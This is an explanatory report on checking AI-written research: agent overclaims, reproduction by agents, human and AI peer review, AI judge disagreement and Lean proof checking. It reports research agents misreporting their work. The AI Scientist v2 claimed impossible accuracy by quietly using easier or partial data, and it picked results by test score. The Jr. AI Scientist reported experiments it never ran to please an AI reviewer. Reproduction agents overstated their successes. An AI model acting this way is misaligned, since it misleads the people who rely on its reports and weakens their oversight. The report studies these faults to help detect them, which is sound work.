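Some overclaims come from choices that a paper leaves out, such as which data to use or which run to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such choices in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from idea to manuscript. They invented a task, sorting strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen the answers in training.

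One experiment used test sets in which 20% or 30% of the answers had been made wrong at random, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 nevertheless reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had used part of the data or made up an easier dataset, and its papers did not always mention this.

In another experiment, they gave each system five finished projects and recorded which one it chose to report or develop further. They then reversed the test scores, so that the project with the worst results on the training and validation data had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that project before the switch, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score inflates the result, just as reporting the best of many runs does.

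Luo and colleagues then measured how much seeing the records helps a reviewer. They assembled 200 projects for each of four faults: a poor choice of benchmark, leaked test data, misleading metrics and selection by test score. Half of each set had the fault, which the researchers sometimes inserted. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried to identify the faulty projects.

| What the model could see | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects flagged | Clean projects flagged |
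|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance. A clean verdict multiplied the odds that a project was free of the fault by only about 1.05. With the logs and code, the factor was about 3.2, which is useful but far from proof. A current model would probably do better, but no model can detect a discarded run from a paper that doesn't mention it.

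Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers. But an agent that can edit its own logs can remove the failed runs, so the computing platform should record every run in a log the agent can't edit.

### Four ways to run the work again

A complete record can show that a run took place, but the result may still be due to luck or a bug. Someone has to rerun at least part of the work to find out. The invented paper on deception, with its claimed cut in deceptive answers from 20% to 2%, illustrates what each kind of rerun can detect.

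The simplest option is to rerun the code with the original random seed. This can expose a number that no run produced, a typing error, or a difference between the released code and the code behind the paper. If the score isn't 2%, the reviewer knows something is wrong or missing. The bug with blank answers may still be there even if the score matches.

Retraining the model with a different random seed tests whether the paper reported a lucky run. In the earlier example of a worthless method, the best of 100 runs brought the rate of deceptive answers down to about 10%. A single new run would have less than a 1% chance of matching that result, so even one repeat can expose a large exaggeration. Detecting a smaller exaggeration takes several repeats, because results vary from run to run.

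Fresh test data can expose leaked answers, or a method that the agent tuned to one set of questions. Large claimed improvements take fewer new questions to test than small ones. On 200 new questions, a model that deceives 20% of the time would give about 40 deceptive answers, while one that deceives 2% of the time would give about four. Random variation is very unlikely to hide that difference. If the true improvement is only from 20% to 15%, the expected counts are 40 and 30, which are too close for one test of this size to separate reliably.

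Independent reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description. It can reveal a bug in the original code, or show that the result depended on a detail the paper left out. The new team should write its own scoring script too, because a copied script would repeat the error with blank answers. A failure to reproduce the result is hard to interpret, because the paper may have described a sound method badly.

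For studies that analyze existing data, researchers can also vary the analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used agents to do this for ten published studies that didn't use controlled experiments. If a result disappears under another reasonable method, the original claim was probably too strong. However, the paper notes that this sensitivity alone doesn't make a study flawed.

### How well agents reproduce papers

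Studies often don't provide enough material for others to rerun them. Angermeir, Amougou and Kreitz (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, started with 85 articles about language models from two 2024 software conferences. Only 18 used OpenAI models and provided research materials, and only five of those were complete enough to run. The team could not fully reproduce any of them, though two seemed partly reproducible. These failures are weak evidence about whether the original results were true, particularly since companies change and withdraw the models they offer online.

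AI agents can now attempt to reproduce results on a larger scale. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose in advance which result the agents should reproduce and limited the GPU time. A separate language model graded the attempts from their logs and outputs.

The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models. The best rate fell to 27% when agents had to train the model themselves, and to 15% when they also had to write the code. For comparison, Edward Raff reported in 2019 that he had reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code, although those were different papers and he had much more time.

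More computing power probably would not have helped much, since failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU allowance on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the accepted range. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, chance, the hardware or the original paper caused the mismatch. They also left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best agents available now may do considerably better.

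With success rates this low, a failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against the paper. Suppose an agent reproduces 41% of true results and 5% of false ones, and a claim starts at even odds. A success raises the probability that the claim is true to about 89%, but a failure lowers it only to about 38%. If the agent has to write the code itself and the rates are 15% and 2%, a failure lowers the probability only to about 46%. A screener who rejected every paper an agent could not reproduce would reject most of the true ones.

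Agents' verdicts on their own work are too unreliable to use without a check. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 successes, while the grader confirmed 73 in total. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted its successes, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27.

A much larger effort took place around ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. According to a summary of Abid's post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which is a good reason not to rely on a single failed attempt.

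Results are similar in social science. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to redo published analyses without the authors' code. The strongest models exactly matched more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors they produced, but had more trouble getting whole tables or papers right.

### What it costs

The published costs cover different kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide.

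| Work done by agents | Cost per paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether a social science paper is reproducible, using an older model | $1.36–$1.52 | 40–43% of assessments correct |
| Try to reproduce one main result in machine learning | $12.21 | 18% of attempts succeeded |
| Reanalyze a published study using other methods | $28–$96 | Shows how far the result depends on the analysis |
| Build a package that others can rerun | $139.61 | Saves money after 8–13 reuses |

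The first row comes from two versions of the system in *PaperRepro* (2026), which used GPT-4o and a smaller model. It shows that a very cheap check can be too inaccurate to be worth running. The second row comes from Salunkhe and colleagues, and its cost rises to $66 per confirmed reproduction with failures included. The reanalyses in *When AI Analysts Disagree* had a median cost of $56 and took about three hours of agent time each.

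The last row comes from *ReproBridge* (2026), which turned 36 machine-learning papers into packages that are easier to rerun. Few papers will be rerun eight times, but a claimed breakthrough might be, so the extra expense makes most sense for such claims. The $139.61 covers only language model use and excludes computing time, auditing and maintenance.

The agents in ResearchArena wrote papers for about $9 each, less than RECLAIM's agents spent on one attempt to reproduce a single result. At these prices, reproducing every paper would cost more than producing it. The figures exclude the time people spent choosing which results to test and deciding what would count as success.

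### When the number is right but the claim is wrong

A number can have a clear source and come out the same on every rerun but still not support the claim. For example, rerunning the Jr. AI Scientist's flawed image test would have given the same scores. Fresh images would not have exposed the leak either if the test program had grouped them the same way, so someone had to read the code.

The same applies to an unfair comparison. If an agent spends a week tuning its own method and uses the default settings for the older one, both results may be reproducible, but the difference between them would reflect the tuning more than the methods. A reviewer has to ask what else could have produced the result and whether the experiment ruled it out.

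Laboratory results are harder to check than formal proofs. A computer can recheck a proof in full, but it cannot repeat a chemical reaction from a data file. The file can show whether the measurements were analyzed correctly, but not whether the sample was contaminated or the instrument was faulty.

In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Ding and colleagues note that later scrutiny focused on how the laboratory had identified its products. A group of chemists reexamined the published X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the work had not discovered any new materials. The chemists could challenge the identifications using only the published data, but establishing what a disputed powder contains may require measuring the sample again or making a new one.

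For a laboratory claim, a screener can ask for the raw instrument data, the full recipe and, where possible, a sample to send to another laboratory. An independent group then has to repeat the experiment. With LK-99 this took a few weeks, because the recipe was public and the ingredients were ordinary. A claim that depends on rare equipment or years of observation may have to remain open for much longer, however good the records are.

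## What human and AI reviewers catch and miss

Even when every number in a paper has a source and every run can be reproduced, a reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. Human peer reviewers used to do this, but conferences and research groups now give part of the job to language models. Researchers can test reviewers by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report, or by sending the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers and comparing their verdicts.

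### How many errors human reviewers find

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, in which reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors. The 607 reviewers received the same three papers, and the researchers had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. In a smaller 1998 study at the same journal, by Fiona Godlee and two colleagues, reviewers found about two of eight planted weaknesses.

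The error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomization, an unfair way of deciding which patients get the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, but fewer than 40% of the others did. An editor who receives one rejection and one acceptance should look closely at the reasons for the rejection, because the other reviewer may have missed the fault.

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which helps catch more errors. If three reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find about 66%. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are harder to see than others, so reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

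The *BMJ* trial was mainly designed to test whether training helps reviewers. Its first report, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), compared reviewers who attended a workshop or used a self-taught course with an untrained group. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organization that promotes open peer review, both trained groups found significantly more major errors soon afterwards, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

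Published papers contain errors that reviewers missed. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 published papers from two machine-learning conferences and a journal. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. It flagged an average of 4.7 possible mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. The researchers examined 316 of the flags themselves and confirmed 263 (83%).

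Most of the mistakes were minor, such as wrong cross-references, and editors don't expect referees to catch all of them. But the checker marked some as potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. Between 24% and 36% of papers had at least one of these, depending on the venue. Those papers didn't necessarily reach false conclusions, since a mistake can confuse a reader without affecting the main result.

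### What reviewers are asked to do and cannot see

A reviewer can miss a planted error and still have done the job. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Conferences also use software to match papers with reviewers, so a paper may go to someone who doesn't know the subject well and has only a few hours to review it.

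A reviewer normally gets the manuscript, sometimes with an appendix or code. The logs and abandoned attempts usually stay with the author. In the invented paper on deception, a careful reviewer could ask how the scoring script treats blank answers, but could not see that the script counts them as honest, or that the agent trained the model ten times and reported the best run.

A reviewer of an AI-written paper cannot see how many other papers the same agent has submitted. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many such papers and announce only the acceptances. One accepted paper is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

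Reviewers also have to judge novelty largely without help. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new.

### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice tested how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2021 its organizers copied 10% of submissions and assigned the copies to separate committees, who did not know about the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the outcome for the 882 papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out. The two committees disagreed on 203 of them (23%). Both accepted 99, and neither accepted the other 580. In the first experiment, in 2014, two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%).

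Two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, so a disagreement rate of 23% shows less consistency than it seems to. The committees in 2021 accepted 22.7% of papers on average. If each had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or about 35%, of papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that.

The result looks worse for accepted papers alone. Of the two committees' 401 acceptances, 203 (51%) were of papers that the other committee rejected, compared with 49.5% in 2014. So if the conference had rerun its reviews, about half of the accepted papers would have been different ones. An acceptance still carries some information, because the other committee accepted 49% of the papers that one committee had accepted but only 15% of those it had rejected.

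Part of the disagreement was over borderline cases. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that a committee had marked as close, the disagreement rate fell to 16%. But the committees disagreed on 24 papers even though each was unanimous.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. One chose 29 papers to highlight with a talk and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. These choices depend on how important and interesting a paper seems, which is also what distinguishes a claimed breakthrough from an ordinary result. A screener should therefore give little weight to one committee's opinion that a result is or isn't a major advance.

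Most of the disagreement seems to have been about merit, not errors. The organizers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four papers for that reason. In two more cases, the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), by the organizers of the first experiment, also concludes that the inconsistency comes from the subjective part of reviewers' judgments.

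There is little sign that committees have come to disagree more as conferences have grown. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used 134,912 reviews from ICLR, a similar conference, to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. The estimated disagreement rate was 20–25% for 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. When tested against the 2021 experiment, the method made committees look somewhat more consistent than they were, so the true rate may be higher.

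### What an AI reviewer does

The largest trial of AI review so far took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. A language model wrote a clearly labeled review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

The system received the paper as a PDF and as converted text. It examined the paper in five stages, covering the problem and its motivation, the presentation, the experiments, the technical correctness and the significance. It could run Python code to check the experiments and the mathematics, and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported statements and revised it. It did not receive the researchers' logs, so it was liable to miss the same problems as a human referee who sees only the manuscript.

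The AAAI system gave no score or recommendation, but other AI reviewers produce scores in various ways. The judge in *Into the Unknown*, which tested research agents on 15 open problems, answers a list of yes-or-no questions using both the paper and the agent's files. It repeats the whole assessment four times, and a program combines the answers into a verdict.

The number of comments an AI reviewer makes can also serve as a crude score of a paper's quality. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on strong and weak papers from past conferences, where the strong papers had many citations, awards or high review scores. The best system made about 22 comments on a weak paper and 16 on a strong one. In a random pair of one weak and one strong paper, the weak one got more comments 83% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Papers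 of middling quality would be harder to separate than these extremes. The test papers also dated from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have learned about their reception in training.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

The most detailed test is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), who planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and covered mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems such as conflicts between methods and results. Twelve systems then reviewed the papers, including Skepthical, which the researchers had built. Skepthical checks equations with algebra software, recalculates numbers with code, and downloads cited papers to see whether they support the claims they are cited for.

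In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields. Bianchi and colleagues tested their checker on 90 errors in five of their own papers. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's AAAI conference.

| Study | Field | Errors found by the best system | Flags judged false |
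|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | Machine learning | 60% | 17% |
| Biswas and colleagues | AI | 64% | Not measured |
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 72% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81% | 13% |

These rates are about twice those of the *BMJ* reviewers, but the comparison is unfair to the humans. The *BMJ* errors were mostly weaknesses in the design of a medical trial, whereas many of the errors in the AI tests were local changes to a formula, number or citation. Language models also inserted most of the errors in the newer tests, and they may be good at spotting the kinds of mistakes they produce. None of these studies gave people and AI systems the same papers. However, the AI systems dated from 2025 and early 2026, and current ones would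 probably find more errors.

The choice of model makes the largest difference, but the instructions also matter a great deal. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Long, specific instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37%, and raised the rate for Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, from 29% to 61%. Claude Code only read the paper when given the short request, but wrote 21 scripts to check the calculations when given the detailed instructions.

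Two smaller models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors. When "an AI reviewer" reportedly finds nothing wrong with a paper, it therefore matters which model it was and what it was told to do.

As a rough guide, suppose an AI reviewer catches 70% of serious errors and wrongly reports a serious error in 10% of sound papers. If it reports no serious error, the odds that the paper is sound rise by a factor of 0.90/0.30, or 3. For a human reviewer who catches 30% of serious errors and has the same false alarm rate, the factor is only about 1.3. Neither factor is large enough to make an improbable breakthrough believable.

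### What AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers are worst at noticing omissions. Seven of Litvak's 100 planted errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, the deleted text was the preregistration statement and a sentence confirming that the paper reported every measure and every excluded participant. None of the AI reviews mentioned possible unreported measures, although a careful reviewer would ask about them. This weakness is serious for papers by research agents, because the runs an agent leaves out can matter more than the ones it reports.

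AI reviewers are also weak at judging importance. In the tests by Biswas and colleagues, the AAAI system found 76% of the planted errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. In written comments on the AI reviews, conference participants complained most often about poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Planted errors can't measure this ability well, because there is often no agreed answer about how important a result is.

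False alarms are a smaller problem than commonly thought, at least for the better systems. Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review the original papers, without planted errors. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 astrophysics papers, and a panel of AI judges and automatic checks found only 3% of them clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers.

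A screener can't reject a paper merely because an AI reviewer found a fault in it. In the same test, Skepthical made about seven comments on each unaltered astrophysics paper, and most were at least defensible, so someone still has to decide which faults affect the claim. When Nguyen and colleagues offered their reviewer to the public, users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

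### Known biases

*Beyond fabrication* surveys research showing that language models can recognize their own writing and tend to prefer it. A model's choice between two answers can also depend on which one it reads first. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI reviews emphasized strengths more than weaknesses and were hardly more critical of worse papers.

These biases could favor AI-written papers even if nobody intends to exploit them. If an agent revises a paper until an AI reviewer approves it, the paper will come to fit that reviewer's biases but may not become more accurate. The Jr. AI Scientist got better reviews during such revision by reporting experiments it had never run. Because unsound papers can pass AI review, the work still needs to be checked even when the review is favorable.

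A judge can also be accurate about what it checks and still mislead readers about the rest. The judge in *Into the Unknown* runs only two or three checks per paper on whether numbers have a source. It rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly on integrity as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the matching program in *Beyond fabrication* could certify only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% in Sol's. This may be because Opus 5.5 reports its headline numbers correctly but is less careful with the others, though the researchers have not confirmed this.

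### A second judge that passed twice as many papers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested how far the integrity results of *Into the Unknown* depend on the judge by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 papers. Claude used the same instructions, questions and scoring program as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, but ran in different software and had different rules for opening files.

The official judge passed six of the 30 papers. The second judge passed 12, including seven that the official judge had failed, and failed one that the official judge had passed. Both judges still ranked the three groups of developers in the same order.

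| Developer of the agent | Papers | Integrity questions failed, official judge | Integrity questions failed, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The second judge, made by Anthropic, was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents. That could be self-preference, but the sample was too small to tell, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

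Chance variation between gradings doesn't explain the gap. On papers that a judge graded more than once, the official judge gave the same answer to 93–99% of the questions and the second judge to 98–100%. Regrading can show that a judge applies its standard consistently, but not that the standard is right. The researchers did not ask experts to settle the disagreements, so we don't know which judge was more accurate.

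The two AI judges disagreed on eight of the 30 papers, or 27%. The human committees at NeurIPS disagreed at a similar rate, although the AI judges had a detailed list of questions and were judging only integrity. If the AI judges had passed papers at random, each at its own actual pass rate, they would have agreed on about 17 papers instead of 22.

A quoted pass rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the papers. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra, with a particular set of questions and tools, judged that 21 of 135 papers met the integrity condition. The other judge might have passed many more. If one company reports that 40% of its agent's papers pass and another reports 20%, the whole difference could come from the judges.

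Comparisons made with a single judge are safer, since the three groups kept the same order when the judge changed. But 30 papers are too few to show that rankings are generally stable. Anyone publishing a pass rate should name the judge, and anyone tracking an agent over time should regrade some old papers whenever the judge changes.

### The case for AI review, and the case against

AI review is fast and cheap. The AAAI system finished all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for less than $1 per paper, while the human side of the process needed more than 28,000 people. In Litvak's test, the leading general models cost about four cents for each planted error they found. At these prices, a screener can run an AI review on every submission and again after every revision.

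AI reviewers can check every equation and table in a paper, including those in an appendix that a tired referee may skip. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and conference officials, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gaps were 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered.

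A third advantage is consistency. A single AI judge with fixed instructions gives much the same verdict each time. In *Into the Unknown*, the official judge's four assessments led to different integrity verdicts for only 11 of the 135 papers. Authors at AAAI also rated AI reviews as more uniform in thoroughness than human reviews, which ranged from excellent to careless. Authors without a famous name or institution may particularly value this consistency.

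The survey is limited evidence because people chose whether to respond and knew which review came from the AI. Authors were also more enthusiastic than reviewers and officials, and a reader can find a review useful even if it is wrong.

Respondents also thought that AI reviews were more likely than human ones to overemphasize minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. Many complained that the AI reviews were too long, which creates work for the people they are meant to help. Some feared that authors would write to please the AI, or that human reviewers would lose their skills.

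Consistency also has a drawback. When human referees make different mistakes, a sound paper that one rejects may do better with the next. If every conference used the same model, its mistakes would be repeated at all of them, whether it rejected a true claim or accepted a false one. Zubeldia and colleagues list dependence on a few AI companies among the main risks of such tools.

### Combining reviewers

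Using several models finds more errors than using one. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the best model found 72% and six models together found 83%. Running one model again helps less than adding other models. Litvak ran the general models three times and found no additional errors.

However, pooling increases the number of comments to check. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. The 11 systems on the leaderboard made 3,641 in total, or about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Nobody checked how many of the comments were correct. A screener could keep only the problems that two or more models report, which would shorten the list but lose some real errors that only one model noticed. Models also share some of their mistakes,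 so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

A single model with good instructions can find nearly as many errors as a more elaborate system. Skepthical, which uses models from three companies, found 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, while GPT-5.5 with a concise set of detailed instructions found 69%. On the machine-learning papers, the gap was less than one percentage point. So it makes sense to improve the instructions before paying for more reviewers.

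Giving a reviewer better evidence can help more than adding another reader of the same manuscript. Luo and colleagues found that a model is much better at spotting faulty projects when it can read the logs and code. Reading the cited papers also helped Skepthical, which found 47% of the false statements about earlier work in the astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same cited papers but never did, so reading them has to be compulsory. Skepthical had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature.

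In a third design, used at AAAI-26, the AI flags possible problems and people decide what to do about them. The AI review was added to at least two human reviews in the first round without replacing any, and people made every decision. The survey results are a good reason to use both kinds of review. Among the reviewers and officials who responded, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

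It is less clear whether the combination led to better decisions. Only 14% of the reviewers and officials said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, and 56% said it had not. Every paper in full review received an AI review, so there was no comparison group. A conference could find out by planting errors in a few volunteered papers, giving AI reviews to a random half of the committees, and counting how many errors each half caught.

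A referee who reads a confident AI review first may adopt its priorities, or read the paper less carefully if the review lists no serious faults. It seems safer for the referee to write down a brief opinion before opening the AI review, and then check the faults it lists. For a claimed breakthrough, the referee should spend most of the time on whether the result matters and what the paper has left out, since the AI reviewers handled these questions worst.

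## Checking AI mathematics for correctness, meaning and novelty

A favorable review, whether from a person or a language model, is fairly weak evidence that a paper is right. Mathematicians can get much stronger evidence by breaking a proof into steps small enough for a program to verify. This checks only whether the theorem is true, so someone still has to confirm that it is the theorem the paper claims to prove and that nobody proved it earlier.

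### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called Lean, which dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

A theorem in Lean has two parts, a formal statement and a proof term. The statement gives the exact claim, and its form determines what the proof term must contain. A proof of "A and B" must contain a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" must be a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of a claim about every number must be a procedure that produces a proof for any given number. A long proof nests millions of these pieces. Authors usually write shorter commands called tactics, which Lean expands into the full term.

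A small program called the kernel then checks that every piece of the term has the required form. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The check is the same whether the author is an expert, a careless student or a language model that guesses. If a tactic has a bug or the model skips a step, the kernel should reject the term.

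Most authors build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed. This saves them from defining prime numbers or integrals again, and it gives readers definitions they have good reason to trust.

### A theorem that is proved but is not the one advertised

The kernel can't tell what an author meant to prove. Take the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. One way to put this formally is that for every number N, there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime. Suppose an agent leaves out "larger than N" and writes this:

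```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
  fun N => ⟨3, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

The first line is the statement and the second is the proof. Whatever N is, the proof uses p = 3, and Lean accepts this because 3 and 5 are both prime. The theorem has the name of a famous conjecture, but it establishes only that one pair of twin primes exists. Rechecking the proof would never expose the problem, because the proof is valid, so someone has to compare the statement with the conjecture.

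Other mistakes in a statement make it impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ disproves it, and Lean will reject any attempted proof. The mistakes to worry about make a statement true but too easy to prove, like the one about twin primes.

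Reading the statement can be a lot of work because the definitions it depends on may be much longer than the statement. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The startup Axiom Math recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

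Buzzard argues that the best evidence for this statement being right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable because the theorem is supposed to give a complete list of groups. If one of the groups were defined incorrectly, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. The same argument would not work for the twin prime example, where the error made the proof possible.

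### Hidden assumptions and bugs in the checker

The reader must also check what the proof assumes. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. An agent that added the conjecture as a fourth axiom could "prove" it in one line. A more common shortcut is the placeholder "sorry", which marks a gap in a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs, points out that one "sorry" in a minor lemma lets Lean accept everything that depends on that lemma. This part of the check is easy because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether it relies on a "sorry".

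A program called Comparator automates more of the work. According to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the user specifies a challenge file, a solution file, the theorems to compare and the axioms allowed. The challenge file contains the statements with their proofs left blank. Comparator confirms that the solution proves those statements using only the allowed axioms, so a person can read the challenge file and its definitions without reading the proof.

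The kernel can have bugs too, and a bug might let it accept a false proof. De Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very effective at finding such bugs. He published two reports on them in August 2026. The usual protection is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug.

One of these checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof, supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into a second programming language with a different compiler.

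Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked to. For now, a misleading statement seems much more likely to cause a false breakthrough than a faulty kernel does.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them less than a day later, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used.

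None of the three had a Lean proof, so the withdrawals are not evidence against formal checking. Lean would almost certainly have caught the error, since a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before. OpenAI had warned readers in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomes review, fixes errors where it can and withdraws a paper where it can't. In his post of 12 November, five weeks later, Buzzard still counted only three withdrawals. That is mildly reassuring, but many of these papers are long and difficult,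 and they may contain errors that nobody has looked for.

The sign error brought down three papers because two of them depended on the third, and other papers in the release have similar dependencies. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that this 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of holding. It therefore makes sense to start by checking the papers that many others rely on.

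OpenAI reported that the model tried about 4,000 problems, a figure that most announcements of this kind leave out. The 372 are about 9% of that number. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems tried, and a special case for another 27% of the 372.

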